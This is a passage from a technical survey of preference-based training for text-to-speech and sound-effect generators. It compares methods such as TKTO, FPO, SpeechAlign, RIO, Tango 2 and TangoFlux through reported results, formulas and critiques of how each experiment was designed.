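The paper's two main claims, 39% higher accuracy and a 54% lower character error rate (CER), match different rows of this table. With unpaired data, TKTO raised accuracy in the female voice by 39% and lowered CER by 41%. The version trained on pairs lowered CER by 54% but hardly changed how often the female voice pronounced the word correctly.

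Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from switching to unpaired data. Ordinary KTO got the word right in 93% to 95% of cases, and the token weights added 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Three Japanese listeners preferred TKTO and KTO almost equally often, in 50.1% and 46.9% of comparisons respectively.

The weights helped more in a similar experiment on the Chinese character 行, which can be read *xíng* or *háng*. Accuracy was 64.5% before training, 68.2% with DPO, 83.2% with unpaired KTO and 89.8% with TKTO.

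Kotoge and Sasaki say that the unpaired methods could use six times as much of the Japanese data as DPO, 9,000 samples instead of 1,500. If the 1,500 samples are pairs, they contain 3,000 clips, so the unpaired methods could use only three times as many clips. The pairs were also unusual because they came only from sentences that the generator sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The experiment didn't include 1,500 randomly chosen unpaired clips, so it doesn't separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of more typical data.

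All of these results come from one model with 0.5 billion parameters, and each language's test concerned a single word or character. They don't show whether the method still works when a dataset contains hundreds of different faults, each in only a few clips.

### FPO: marking the faulty part of a clip

Another way to locate a fault is to label it directly. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced fine-grained preference optimization (FPO), which still uses matched pairs but marks the segments where something went wrong. Training computes the loss only on those segments.

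Automatic systems did most of the labelling. Yao and colleagues generated several clips for each input with CosyVoice and scored them for intelligibility, sound quality, speaker similarity and duration. The best and worst clips formed a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labelling the segments depended on the type of fault:

- For mispronunciations and abnormal silences, a speech recogniser and a detector of voice activity found the start and end times.
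- For unnatural pauses, a text language model marked where a speaker should pause, and professional annotators judged the clips against those marks. Software then aligned the marks with the audio.
- For repetitions and truncated speech, a recogniser compared the clip with the text. Everything after the start of the fault counted as faulty, because such errors tend to spoil the rest of the clip.

People therefore helped locate only one of these kinds of fault, though the paper's limitations section describes the annotation as manual and labour-intensive. It doesn't report how many clips the annotators heard or how long they took.

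| Training | Utterances | CER, Mandarin | WER, English | Bad cases, Mandarin / English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.26% | 6.97% | 31% / 24% |
| DPO | 1,000 | 7.76% | 6.54% | 17% / 13% |
| DPO | 5,000 | 4.14% | 3.85% | 9% / 8% |
| FPO | 1,000 | 3.92% | 3.15% | 8% / 5% |
| FPO | 5,000 | 3.11% | 2.56% | 3% / 2% |

A bad case is a clip with an error rate above 20% or a predicted MOS below 3. FPO with 1,000 utterances did slightly better on every measure than DPO with 5,000. In another comparison on small Mandarin datasets, FPO with 200 utterances matched the CER that the best baseline reached with 800.

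FPO needs fewer utterances, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that each one is harder to label. If people did all the labelling, FPO would keep its advantage over DPO in the table unless marking the faults took more than five times as long per utterance. Where software marks the faults, this adds little work, but the recogniser then also limits what the generator can learn. Versions of the same recogniser, Whisper, both located mispronunciations and measured the error rates in the test.

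Listeners also favored FPO, preferring it to DPO 44% of the time and DPO to FPO 29% of the time, and called the rest ties or nearly so. Yao and colleagues also trained CosyVoice with UNO, which reached 5.36% CER in Mandarin and 4.79% WER in English. These error rates fall between those of DPO and FPO with 1,000 utterances. UNO beat FPO on speaker similarity and predicted quality. Segment labels seem most useful for fixing local mistakes and less useful when the whole voice sounds slightly wrong.

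Newer systems combine feedback on the whole clip with feedback on smaller parts of it. In M5-TTS, Li and colleagues used GRPO with two scores that don't require human listeners. One covers speaker similarity and pausing across the clip, and the other depends on whether the recogniser got each character right. Each token's final advantage is the clip's score plus half of the token's local score.

### When a single label is weaker than a comparison

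A good-or-bad label depends on the listener's standard, which shifts. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied listeners' habit of spreading their ratings over the whole scale by running a series of tests, each with fewer and better systems than the last. If listeners do the same with good-or-bad labels, a clip that passes among the faulty outputs of an early generator may fail among those of its successor. A developer who adds new labels to old ones would then be training on two different standards. In a comparison, one listener judges both clips by the same standard, so much of this drift cancels.

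Unpaired labels also depend on the difficulty of the input as well as the quality of the clip. If 95% of clips are good for the easy half of the texts and 40% are good for the hard half, then 92% of the bad labels fall on hard texts. Training makes all of those clips less likely, even though some may be the best the generator could do. UNO's varied voice samples create a similar risk, since a clip may sound bad only because it faithfully copies a poor recording.

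In a related result, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a fixed amount to the reward of every output for one input leaves all pairwise preferences unchanged, but changes the value of each single output if the reference point stays the same. KTO's shared estimate of $z_0$ cannot correct for this shift. Labelling several clips of the same text together, as UNO's three listeners did, removes the effect of the text's difficulty but not the effect of the voice sample's difficulty.

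A rough calculation shows when these problems outweigh the benefit of using every label. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$ be the variation in quality between clips for one input, which is what the generator should learn from. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{diff}}$ be the variation in difficulty between inputs, $\sigma^2_{\text{std}}$ the variation in listeners' standards, and $\sigma^2_{\text{ear}}$ the remaining noise in judging a clip. The ratio of signal to noise is then

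$$\text{single label: }\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{in}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{diff}}+\sigma^2_{\text{std}}+\sigma^2_{\text{ear}}}\qquad\qquad \text{comparison: }\frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{in}}}{2\sigma^2_{\text{ear}}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{in}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{ear}}}$$

A comparison gives a less noisy label but requires listening to two clips. Per clip heard, single labels are more informative as long as $\sigma^2_{\text{diff}}+\sigma^2_{\text{std}}$ is smaller than $\sigma^2_{\text{ear}}$. None of the UNO, TKTO or FPO experiments spent equal listening time on both kinds of label, so they don't show whether this holds for speech.

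Whether single labels or paired comparisons work better probably depends on the kind of fault. Whether a voice said *karai* or *tsurai* has a correct answer that doesn't change with the listener's mood or the other clips in the session, so single labels suit TKTO's task well. Naturalness has no fixed standard, so once a generator makes few outright mistakes, asking which of two clips sounds more natural is likely to give more useful labels than asking whether each one is good.

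## Preference pairs built without listeners: SpeechAlign and RIO

UNO's labels came from networks trained on human ratings. Two other methods from 2024 are meant to separate good clips from bad ones without listener ratings of those clips. SpeechAlign treats a recording of a person as better than the model's own version of the same sentence. Reverse inference optimization (RIO) checks whether a model can use its own output as a voice sample.

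### The mismatch behind SpeechAlign

In *SpeechAlign*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked on a two-stage TTS system whose codec represents speech with eight layers of tokens. A language model predicts the first layer from the text, and a second network fills in the other seven from that layer and a three-second voice sample. During training, the first layers given to the second network all came from real recordings, but in use the language model generates them.

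To measure the effect of the mismatch, the researchers tested the second network with first layers from recordings and with generated ones. The word error rate (WER) was 5.9% with layers from recordings and 7.2% with generated layers, and speaker similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.87. The original recordings had a WER of 3.4%, so turning them into tokens and back added more errors than the mismatch did.

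Zhang, Li and colleagues then built 50,000 preference pairs from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. For each sentence, the recording's first layer was the preferred example and the language model's was the rejected one. As a check, people compared 100 of these pairs after the second network turned both sides into sound. They preferred the recording's version in 71% of pairs and the model's in 8%, and called the rest ties. This was the only human judgement of the training data. The researchers called the method "learning from human feedback" in their preprint, then changed this to "preference optimization" in the conference version.

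### Four ways to use the pairs

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared four uses of the same pairs:

- **Chain of hindsight** trains the model on both clips, with a request for high-quality speech before the preferred one and for low-quality speech before the rejected one. Users then always ask for high quality.
- **Best-of-N** trains a reward model on the pairs and uses it to pick one of several outputs. The generator stays the same.
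- **PPO** uses that reward model for reinforcement learning.
- **DPO** trains directly on the pairs. The researchers repeated it in rounds, each time generating new rejected examples with the improved model. From the second round on, they mixed these with the previous round's examples.

Six people rated each test clip for quality and for similarity to the voice sample. These are the results on LibriSpeech:

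| Version | WER | Quality | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.2% | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| More ordinary training on recordings | 8.0% | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| Chain of hindsight | 7.3% | 3.33 | 3.47 |
| Best-of-N | 8.0% | 3.40 | 3.70 |
| PPO | 7.1% | 3.60 | 3.87 |
| DPO, one round | 6.7% | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| DPO, two rounds | 6.2% | 3.67 | 3.40 |
| DPO, three rounds | 6.0% | 3.73 | 3.93 |
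| Human recordings | 4.0% | 4.40 | 4.06 |

In the control in the second row, further training on the same recordings without rejected examples made the speech slightly worse, so the gains came from the contrast between preferred and rejected examples. On speakers from another dataset, three rounds of DPO raised the quality rating only from 3.27 to 3.47.

The listening test was probably small. Nearly every average is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests about 30 ratings per system, or five clips heard by six people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the half-point gain after three rounds is only about twice its standard error.

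A fourth round made the model worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the rejected clips had become too similar to the preferred ones to learn from. Wrong labels may also have contributed. As the model improves, listeners should prefer its version more often, but the method still marks it as rejected. The researchers report only one human check of the pairs, so the number of wrong labels by the fourth round is unknown.

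### What a recording teaches

A short calculation shows what a model learns from these pairs. Let $p_{\text{rec}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability of a clip among recordings of the text $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ its probability under the generator. When every preferred clip is a recording and every rejected clip comes from the generator, the reward that best fits the Bradley–Terry formula is

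$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{rec}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each text. The reward therefore measures how strongly a clip's tokens point to a recording. Any regular difference counts, including microphone noise or a codec pattern that no listener can hear.

In SpeechAlign, the language model's internal representations of recorded and generated tokens formed two separate clusters before training, though listeners couldn't tell which was better in a fifth of pairs. After training, the clusters merged. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this as proof that they closed the gap between recorded and generated tokens, but it doesn't show how much of that gap was audible.

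Putting this reward into the first section's formula for the best generator gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{rec}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, the best generator reproduces the distribution of recordings. The loss printed in the SpeechAlign paper has no $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of a clip's probability among recordings to its probability under the generator is raised to the tenth power, so a clip that is twice as probable among recordings has its weight multiplied by 1,024 instead of 2. Training usually stops long before reaching this optimum, but it still pushes the generator to exaggerate whatever distinguishes recordings from its own output.

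This may help explain why DPO made so many more errors at a low $\beta$ in the previous section's CosyVoice experiment, where the preferred clips were recordings.

A model also can't learn from these pairs how to choose between two good readings. Suppose an audiobook narrator stresses "she" in "I thought she knew", and the model stresses "knew". Both may suit the text, but the model's version becomes the rejected example because a machine made it. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that real human preferences, with separate judgements of qualities such as rhythm and timbre, could work better.

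### Later tests of recordings as preferred examples

Chen and colleagues objected in the UNO paper that a model's output is not necessarily worse than a recording. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this has become a serious problem with stronger generators. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* compared recordings with speech from a stronger TTS model, Qwen3-TTS, as the preferred examples for two generators. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, trained a model to produce laughter, coughs and sighs within speech. They compared recordings with the best of eight clips from the model itself. All the results below use DPO:

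| Generator | Error rate before | Recordings preferred | Synthetic speech preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 3.9% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 9.5% | 18.1% | 7.5% |
| CosyVoice2, with laughter and coughs | 3.5% | 93.4% | 2.6% |

The first two rows show WER, and the third shows a character error rate that also counts missing or wrong vocal sounds. Recordings increased errors in all three cases, and synthetic speech reduced them.

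Part of the reason is that generators train on a recording's tokens, which lose some of its quality. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* found that recordings were easier to recognise than CosyVoice's speech, but lost most of that advantage when converted into CosyVoice's tokens and back. An automatic quality predictor also rated the original recordings below CosyVoice's output, 4.15 against 4.48. The study had no listeners, so people might not agree with the predictor.

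Incorrect labels don't fully explain the damage. In another version, Li, Xu and colleagues used a recording only when it had a lower error rate than the model's best clip, but the trained model still had an error rate of 65.2%. This suggests that the difference between recorded and generated tokens was itself a problem, as the formula above implies. DPO was also fragile in this setup. Even training on the model's own clips led to an error rate of 31.3% after a second pass through the data.

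Adding the ordinary training loss to DPO reduced the 93.4% to 9.4%, still well above the starting point. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* tried a gentler approach in which the preferred example began with tokens from a recording and the generator completed it, followed by a second stage with full recordings. This cut GPT-SoVITS's error rate from 18.1% to 9.5%, only returning it to its starting level.

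SpeechAlign may have worked better because its generator's speech was much worse than the recordings. Listeners rated the generated speech 3.20 for quality and the recordings 4.40, so most of the labels were probably right at first.

Listeners don't always prefer the human version for content either. *Align-SLM* (2024) describes a model that continues a spoken passage without using text. Listeners rated its continuations as more meaningful than the real ones. The paper suggests that the real continuations, which came from audiobooks, depended on context the listeners hadn't heard.

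### RIO: using the output as a voice sample

The mismatch in SpeechAlign was between two networks, but a single language model has a similar problem. During training, it predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a real recording, while in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself, so small errors can build up. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Robust Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Reverse Inference Optimization* that good generated speech should also work as a starting point for more speech.

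Suppose the voice sample is a recording of a man saying "The ferry leaves at nine", and the text to speak is "She left her umbrella on the kitchen table". RIO works as follows:

1. **Forward.** The model speaks the umbrella sentence in the man's voice.
2. **Reverse.** The generated umbrella clip becomes the voice sample, and the model uses it to speak the ferry sentence.
3. **Scoring.** MOSNet scores both generated clips. If the umbrella clip gets 4.2 and the new ferry clip 2.6, the average is 3.4. Another umbrella clip that gets 4.0 in both directions ranks higher, even though its forward score is lower.
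4. **Selection.** After 2,000 such trials, the clips with the highest averages become good examples and those with the lowest become bad ones. A speech recogniser then removes good examples with a WER above 10% and bad ones below it. This leaves 200 of each.
5. **Training.** The model learns from these single-clip labels with UNO's loss, but without the uncertainty weights.

RIO therefore does have a judge, and like UNO it relies on old human ratings instead of new ones.

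The argument for the reverse step comes from Bayes' theorem. Let $X$ be the voice sample, $Y$ the generated speech, and $T_X$ and $T_Y$ their texts. If each clip on its own depends only on its own text, then

$$P(Y\mid T_Y,T_X,X)=\frac{P(Y\mid T_Y)}{P(X\mid T_X)}\;P(X\mid T_X,T_Y,Y)$$

The left side is the probability of the umbrella clip given the ferry recording, and the last term is the probability of the ferry recording given the umbrella clip. Hu and colleagues treat the fraction as constant, so that raising one probability raises the other.

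The denominator is constant for a given voice sample, but the numerator varies because a fluent reading of the umbrella sentence is more probable than a garbled one. The reverse probability therefore measures how well the two clips fit together, but it is a poor measure of whether $Y$ is good speech in itself, which MOSNet's forward score helps assess. RIO never calculates these probabilities, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

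### What the reverse step adds

The reverse step revealed faults that did not show in the forward score. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 inputs for which both the smaller and larger VoiceCraft models produced speech with a predicted MOS above 3. When they used these clips as voice samples, 35% of the smaller model's clips led to poor speech, compared with 9% of the larger model's. The smaller model's clips that failed in reverse had an average forward score of 3.79, compared with 3.90 for those that passed, so the forward score alone would barely have separated them.

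The main test used the smaller model on clips of 5 to 16 seconds. A bad case in this table is a clip with a WER above 20%:

| Model | WER | Speaker similarity | Predicted MOS | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | 35.3% | 0.79 | 3.36 | 51% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by RIO's scores | 11.3% | 0.92 | 4.11 | 17% |
| The same with extra weight for large score gaps | 9.2% | 0.93 | 4.15 | 15% |
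| RIO without the reverse step | 6.8% | 0.93 | 4.20 | 11% |
| RIO | 3.4% | 0.96 | 4.40 | 4% |
| Human recordings | 1.3% | – | 4.48 | 0% |

The fourth and fifth rows show that adding the reverse step halved the WER and removed nearly two thirds of the remaining bad cases. Predicted MOS is weaker evidence because MOSNet also chose the training clips, but six listeners confirmed the overall improvement on 60 clips. Their average rating was 3.22 for VoiceCraft, 4.18 for RIO and 4.54 for recordings.

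RIO's gains were smaller on the larger VoiceCraft model, where WER fell from 2.8% to 1.7%. Before RIO training, that model already had a lower WER than the smaller model had afterward.

The experiments don't show whether returning to the original sentence matters. RIO scores only the quality of the new ferry clip and never compares it with the man's recording. Using the umbrella clip to prompt any third sentence might work just as well. Hu and colleagues come close to this idea when they say that a good generated clip should be able to prompt any new speech.

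Passing in both directions also doesn't mean people enjoy the voice. A steady, flat reading may be easier to continue than a lively one, and the researchers didn't measure expressiveness. If the model produced two clips of "I thought she knew" with the stress on different words, both could pass, and RIO would mark both as good without ranking them.

### Speech without human transcripts

Preference training can also remove the need for people to write transcripts. Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi (2025), in *Beyond Labeled Datasets*, used Whisper to transcribe two speech collections and a language model to write 15,000 more texts. The TTS model xTTSv2 then generated ten readings of each text, using the recordings only as voice samples. The researchers ranked the readings with automatic measures of wording, speaker similarity and quality. They paired the second best with the second worst because they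 thought the extremes would make the choice too obvious.

On VCTK, which has many speakers, DPO with the extra texts reduced WER from 2.0% to 1.3%. Ordinary training on human transcripts raised it from 2.0% to 4.1%, which makes it a weak baseline, since the model also beat it without any further training. On LJ Speech, which has one speaker, the same DPO method did worse than ordinary training on human transcripts, with a WER of 6.4% against 5.6%.

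Listeners found no clear difference between the two approaches. Across both collections, DPO with the extra texts was ahead by 0.12 points on speaker similarity and 0.06 on naturalness and clarity, on a scale from −3 to 3. Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi call the two statistically equivalent. But with only 83 comparisons, the margins of error are roughly 0.3 and 0.4 points, so either approach could still be modestly better.

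DPO worked much better when applied directly to the original xTTSv2 than when the model was first trained on Whisper's transcripts. Adding that first stage gave a WER on VCTK of 8.7% with the extra texts and 27.3% without them. The researchers suggest that it left the model with too little variety, but they didn't test this. The result is surprising because the pairs came from the version trained on Whisper's transcripts, so they should have suited it best.

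### Where recent systems get their examples

Several recent systems use the model's own output for both clips in each pair. *JoyVoice* (2025) pairs readings without character errors with readings of the same text that have them. *EmpDPO* (2026), which teaches a model to stress chosen words, accepts a pair only if both clips pass checks on wording, sound quality and speaker similarity. These filters reduce the chance that the model learns to recognise an irrelevant flaw in the rejected clips.

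*GEPARD* (2026) describes a way to get better preferred examples without recordings, used to stop a model from generating audio after it should have finished. For difficult voices, a slower procedure produced the preferred clips by running the model twice to strengthen the influence of the text. DPO then trained the model to get similar results in a single run.

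## Similarity scores in place of listeners for sound effects: Tango 2 and TangoFlux

A speech recogniser can check whether a TTS model said the right words, but a sound effect has no transcript to check against. In 2024, two projects led from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, Tango 2 and TangoFlux, used CLAP to choose their preference pairs. CLAP is the pair of networks on which BATON had built its reward model. Unlike BATON, which needed people to label clips, the new methods needed people only to test the result.

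### How CLAP scores a clip

CLAP stands for contrastive language–audio pretraining. One network turns a clip into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for a caption. The CLAP score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$s(a,t)=\frac{e_a\cdot e_t}{\|e_a\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

It is 1 when the embeddings of audio $a$ and text $t$ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

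CLAP learns from recordings with captions. One version started with 128,000 such pairs and a later one used 4.6 million, according to *Audio Entailment* (2024). In each batch of $N$ pairs, training rewards CLAP for matching every caption to its own recording and every recording to its own caption:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(e_{t_i}\cdot e_{a_i}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(e_{t_i}\cdot e_{a_j}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(e_{a_i}\cdot e_{t_i}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(e_{a_i}\cdot e_{t_j}/\tau)}\right)$$

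The first fraction is the probability of picking the right recording for caption $i$, and the second is the probability of picking the right caption for recording $i$. The learned number $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

The other captions in a batch usually describe other sounds, such as a kettle or a motorbike. CLAP can therefore match "a dog barks, then thunder rumbles" to its recording just by detecting a dog and thunder. The batch rarely includes the same two sounds in the opposite order, so training rarely requires CLAP to learn order. The same goes for counts, such as two knocks instead of three.

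*CompA* (2023) introduced a test whose captions name the same events in different orders. In *AQAScore* (2026), Kuan, Chang and Lee ran five ordinary versions of CLAP on it. The best one matched clips to captions correctly 9% of the time, and captions to clips 22%. They describe 24% as near random. CLAP can do worse than guessing because a model that ignores order picks the same clip for both captions and always gets one wrong. *Don't CLAP* (2026) reports a similar weakness in music, where such models can't tell a distorted guitar over a clean piano from the reverse.

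CLAP scores also predict realism poorly. *Cottage* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with listeners' ratings of sound quality on two test sets and found correlations of only 0.38 and 0.20.

CLAP scores agree only modestly with listeners, even on how well a clip fits its caption, which is what CLAP should measure. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores with listeners' ratings for 2,405 clips from *RELATE* (2025), a collection of human relevance ratings. The rank correlation was 0.28 overall and 0.18 for clips from Tango, the generator that BATON had trained. Kuan and colleagues got between 0.35 and 0.43 on the same collection with their five versions.

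They also tested CLAP as a labeller, on pairs in which BATON's annotators had approved one clip and rejected another for the same caption. The best version of CLAP chose the approved clip in 69% of pairs with two sounds and 62% of pairs with three. By the formula in the SpeechJudge section, these labels have training values of 0.14 and 0.06, compared with 0.23 for one of SpeechJudge's English votes. CLAP labels cost almost nothing, so a developer can produce many more of them, but extra labels don't correct mistakes that CLAP makes consistently.

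### Tango 2: making clips that should lose

Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *Tango 2*, started from Tango and 14,000 varied captions from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned recordings. They produced losing clips in three ways:

- **Ranking.** Tango made four clips of each caption, either all with 50 denoising steps or with 5, 25, 50 and 100. The clip with the highest CLAP score became the winner, and each of the other three became a loser.
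- **Changing the content.** GPT-4 rewrote captions so that they were slightly wrong. For example, cheering people and race cars became an applauding crowd and bicycles. Tango's clip of the altered caption became the loser for the original one.
- **Changing the order.** For captions with words such as "before" or "then", GPT-4 mostly rearranged the events. A man speaking before a sewing machine starts became a sewing machine followed by a man. Some rewrites also swapped one of the sounds, for instance replacing the sewing machine with a blender.

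With altered captions, the label comes from how the researchers made the clip. It could therefore teach the generator about order, which CLAP mostly can't hear. However, Tango doesn't always follow its captions, so the researchers also filtered every pair with two versions of CLAP, and kept it only if it met both sets of limits:

| Condition | First CLAP model | Second CLAP model |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | at least 0.45 | at least 0.60 |
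| Loser's score | at least 0.40 | at least 0 |
| Winner's lead | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

The minimum lead removes pairs too close to rank reliably. The upper limit and the minimum for losers remove clips so bad that the generator would learn little from them. This left 15,025 pairs, which the researchers released as Audio-Alpaca. Of these, 5,729 came from ranking, 4,544 from changed content and 4,752 from changed order.

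The filter probably removes many of the third method's pairs. If two clips differ only in the order of their sounds, CLAP gives them similar scores, so the pair falls short of the minimum lead. A pair in which one clip has a blender in place of the sewing machine is more likely to pass.

### DPO with denoising errors, and what it achieved

Tango 2 uses the diffusion version of DPO, which works with denoising errors instead of probabilities. Training adds noise to both clips and measures how well the generator estimates that noise, compared with a frozen copy:

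$$d_\theta(x)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_n,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_n,t)\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta'\,(d_\theta(x^w)-d_\theta(x^l))\big)\big]$$

Here $x_n$ is the clip with noise $\epsilon$ added at step $n$, and $\beta'$ combines the usual $\beta$ with a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the generator gets better at denoising the winner $x^w$ relative to the loser $x^l$. Training took about 3.5 hours on two GPUs.

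At least four people rated each clip for 50 captions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatic measures cover more clips:

| Measure | Tango | Tango 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the caption, listeners | 3.77 | 4.07 |
| Sound quality, listeners | 3.81 | 3.99 |
| CLAP score | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Fréchet audio distance (lower is better) | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Errors in the order of events | 88.2% | 87.0% |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the gain in fit is roughly three times its standard error and the gain in quality about twice. This is fairly good evidence that training on pairs chosen without listeners can produce a generator that listeners prefer.

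The evidence that the generator learned about order is much weaker. Majumder and colleagues describe a major improvement in timing, but order errors barely fell. Listeners' ratings of how well the audio fit the caption rose by 0.32 for captions that specify timing and by 0.28 for the others, so most of the improvement was not specific to timing.

Training only on ranked clips left the CLAP score at 0.54. Training only on altered captions raised it to 0.56, though that set was also larger.

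### TangoFlux: ranking, training and ranking again

Audio-Alpaca is a fixed set of clips from one version of one generator. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *TANGOFLUX*, replaced it with a loop that they call CLAP-ranked preference optimization (CRPO). TangoFlux is a flow-matching model, smaller and faster than Tango 2. In each round:

1. The current model generates five clips for each of 20,000 captions.
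2. CLAP scores them, and the best and worst clips for each caption form a pair.
3. The model trains on the 20,000 pairs with DPO.
4. The trained model generates the clips for the next round.

Five rounds require 500,000 ten-second clips. Listening to them all once would take about 1,400 hours and cost nearly 17,000 dollars at the 12 dollars an hour assumed earlier.

Suppose the caption is "A dog barks, then thunder rumbles", and the five clips get these invented scores:

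| Clip | Contents | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bark, then thunder | 0.52 |
| B | Thunder, then bark | 0.55 |
| C | Both at once, with a loud hiss | 0.47 |
| D | Bark only | 0.38 |
| E | Rain only | 0.21 |

CRPO pairs B with E. The model learns to include a dog and thunder, which is useful, but B, the preferred example, has them in the wrong order. Tango 2's filter would reject this pair because E scores below 0.40. It would also reject B paired with A, because their scores differ by only 0.03, but it could accept B paired with C. A listener would have chosen A, but neither method uses A as a winner.

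After a round of training, all five new clips might contain both rain and thunder and score between 0.55 and 0.60. The next pair would then differ in something finer, such as how clear the thunder is. Keeping the old pair would mean still training the model to avoid clips with only rain, which it no longer makes.

### Why old pairs stop helping

Hung and colleagues compared five rounds of training with new clips each round against five rounds that reused the first set. With the reused set, the CLAP score peaked in the second round and by the fifth was lower than after the first round. With new clips, it rose until the fourth round. They also measured a KL divergence, which compares the sounds that a classifier detects in a generated clip with those in a real recording for the same caption. Lower values are better. The divergence fell throughout with new clips, but with the reused set it ended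 higher than after the first round.

In TangoFlux's main results, CRPO raised the CLAP score from 0.431 to 0.480. The score was 0.453 after one round, so more than half of the gain came from later rounds.

Hung and colleagues suggest that the model over-optimises the old pairs because each round also replaces the frozen copy that is meant to hold it back. The formula for the best generator in the first section shows why this matters. If every round reached its optimum for the same reward $r$, then after $k$ rounds the generator would be

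$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

Five rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a fifth of the original $\beta$, so the penalty for drifting is much weaker. Fresh pairs let CLAP score what the generator produces now, including any new faults that CLAP can detect, but they don't restore the penalty.

As described in the first section, DPO's loss can fall even while the winning and losing clips both become less probable. Hung and colleagues saw the errors on both clips grow in TangoFlux, so they added the ordinary flow-matching loss on the winning clip to limit the growth. Both errors still grew, but more slowly, and the CLAP score was higher.

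*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* also used CRPO for the final step of the TuneJury-trained music generator described earlier. That step had no measurable effect, but it used only a tenth as many pairs as one TangoFlux round, so the result is weak evidence about CRPO at full scale.

### Reinforcement learning and a different judge

GRPO, which researchers applied to sound effects in 2026, also works with fresh clips but uses every score. In the example above, the average is 0.426 and the standard deviation is 0.122. Clips A, B and C get advantages of 0.77, 1.01 and 0.36, while D and E get −0.38 and −1.76. This makes better use of the five clips, but clip B, which is in the wrong order, still gets the largest reward.

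Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, used GRPO on TangoFlux with three rewards: the CLAP score, the Fréchet audio distance and the KL divergence. They had first trained the model on more detailed captions written by a language model, which raised its CLAP score from 0.33 to 0.55. GRPO then added much less:

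| Reward | Fréchet distance | KL divergence | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161.9 | 1.028 | 0.546 |
| CLAP score only | 171.8 | 1.060 | 0.565 |
| Fréchet distance only | 157.7 | 1.090 | 0.553 |
| KL divergence only | 167.5 | 1.021 | 0.559 |
| All three | 158.8 | 1.012 | 0.567 |

Lower is better in the first two columns. Each reward improved its own measure, but rewarding only the CLAP score made the other two worse. Combining the rewards avoided that trade-off. The differences are small, though, and those in the CLAP column are all smaller than the margins of about 0.03 that Gu and colleagues report for that score.

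Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonate*, replaced CLAP with an audio language model. Their generator makes 24 clips for each caption, and Qwen2.5-Omni answers whether each clip contains the sounds described. The reward is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two permitted answers:

$$R=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

GRPO also needs a probability for each step of generation, but flow matching normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise. Resonate adds a little randomness to every step, so that training can make some steps more likely than others.

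The yes-or-no reward comes from Kuan and colleagues. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, it picked the approved clip in 71% of BATON's two-sound pairs and 68% of the harder three-sound pairs, where its advantage over CLAP was larger. When they asked the same model directly which clip was better, it picked the approved one only 56% and 54% of the time. On CompA's order test, the yes-or-no reward scored 52% for matching clips to captions, against CLAP's 9%.

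Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, have the judge check explicitly that the requested events are present and in the right order, whereas Resonate's question covers only which sounds are present.

| Training of Resonate | CLAP score | "Yes" score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.458 | 0.651 |
| DPO | 0.462 | 0.676 |
| GRPO with CLAP reward | 0.479 | 0.711 |
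| GRPO with "yes" reward | 0.476 | 0.737 |

Training with either reward gave most of the improvement. GRPO with CLAP achieved about 70% of the gain in the "yes" score, even though it never trained on that score. The comparison with DPO is less informative because it covers only one setting.

### When similar scores train and test the generator

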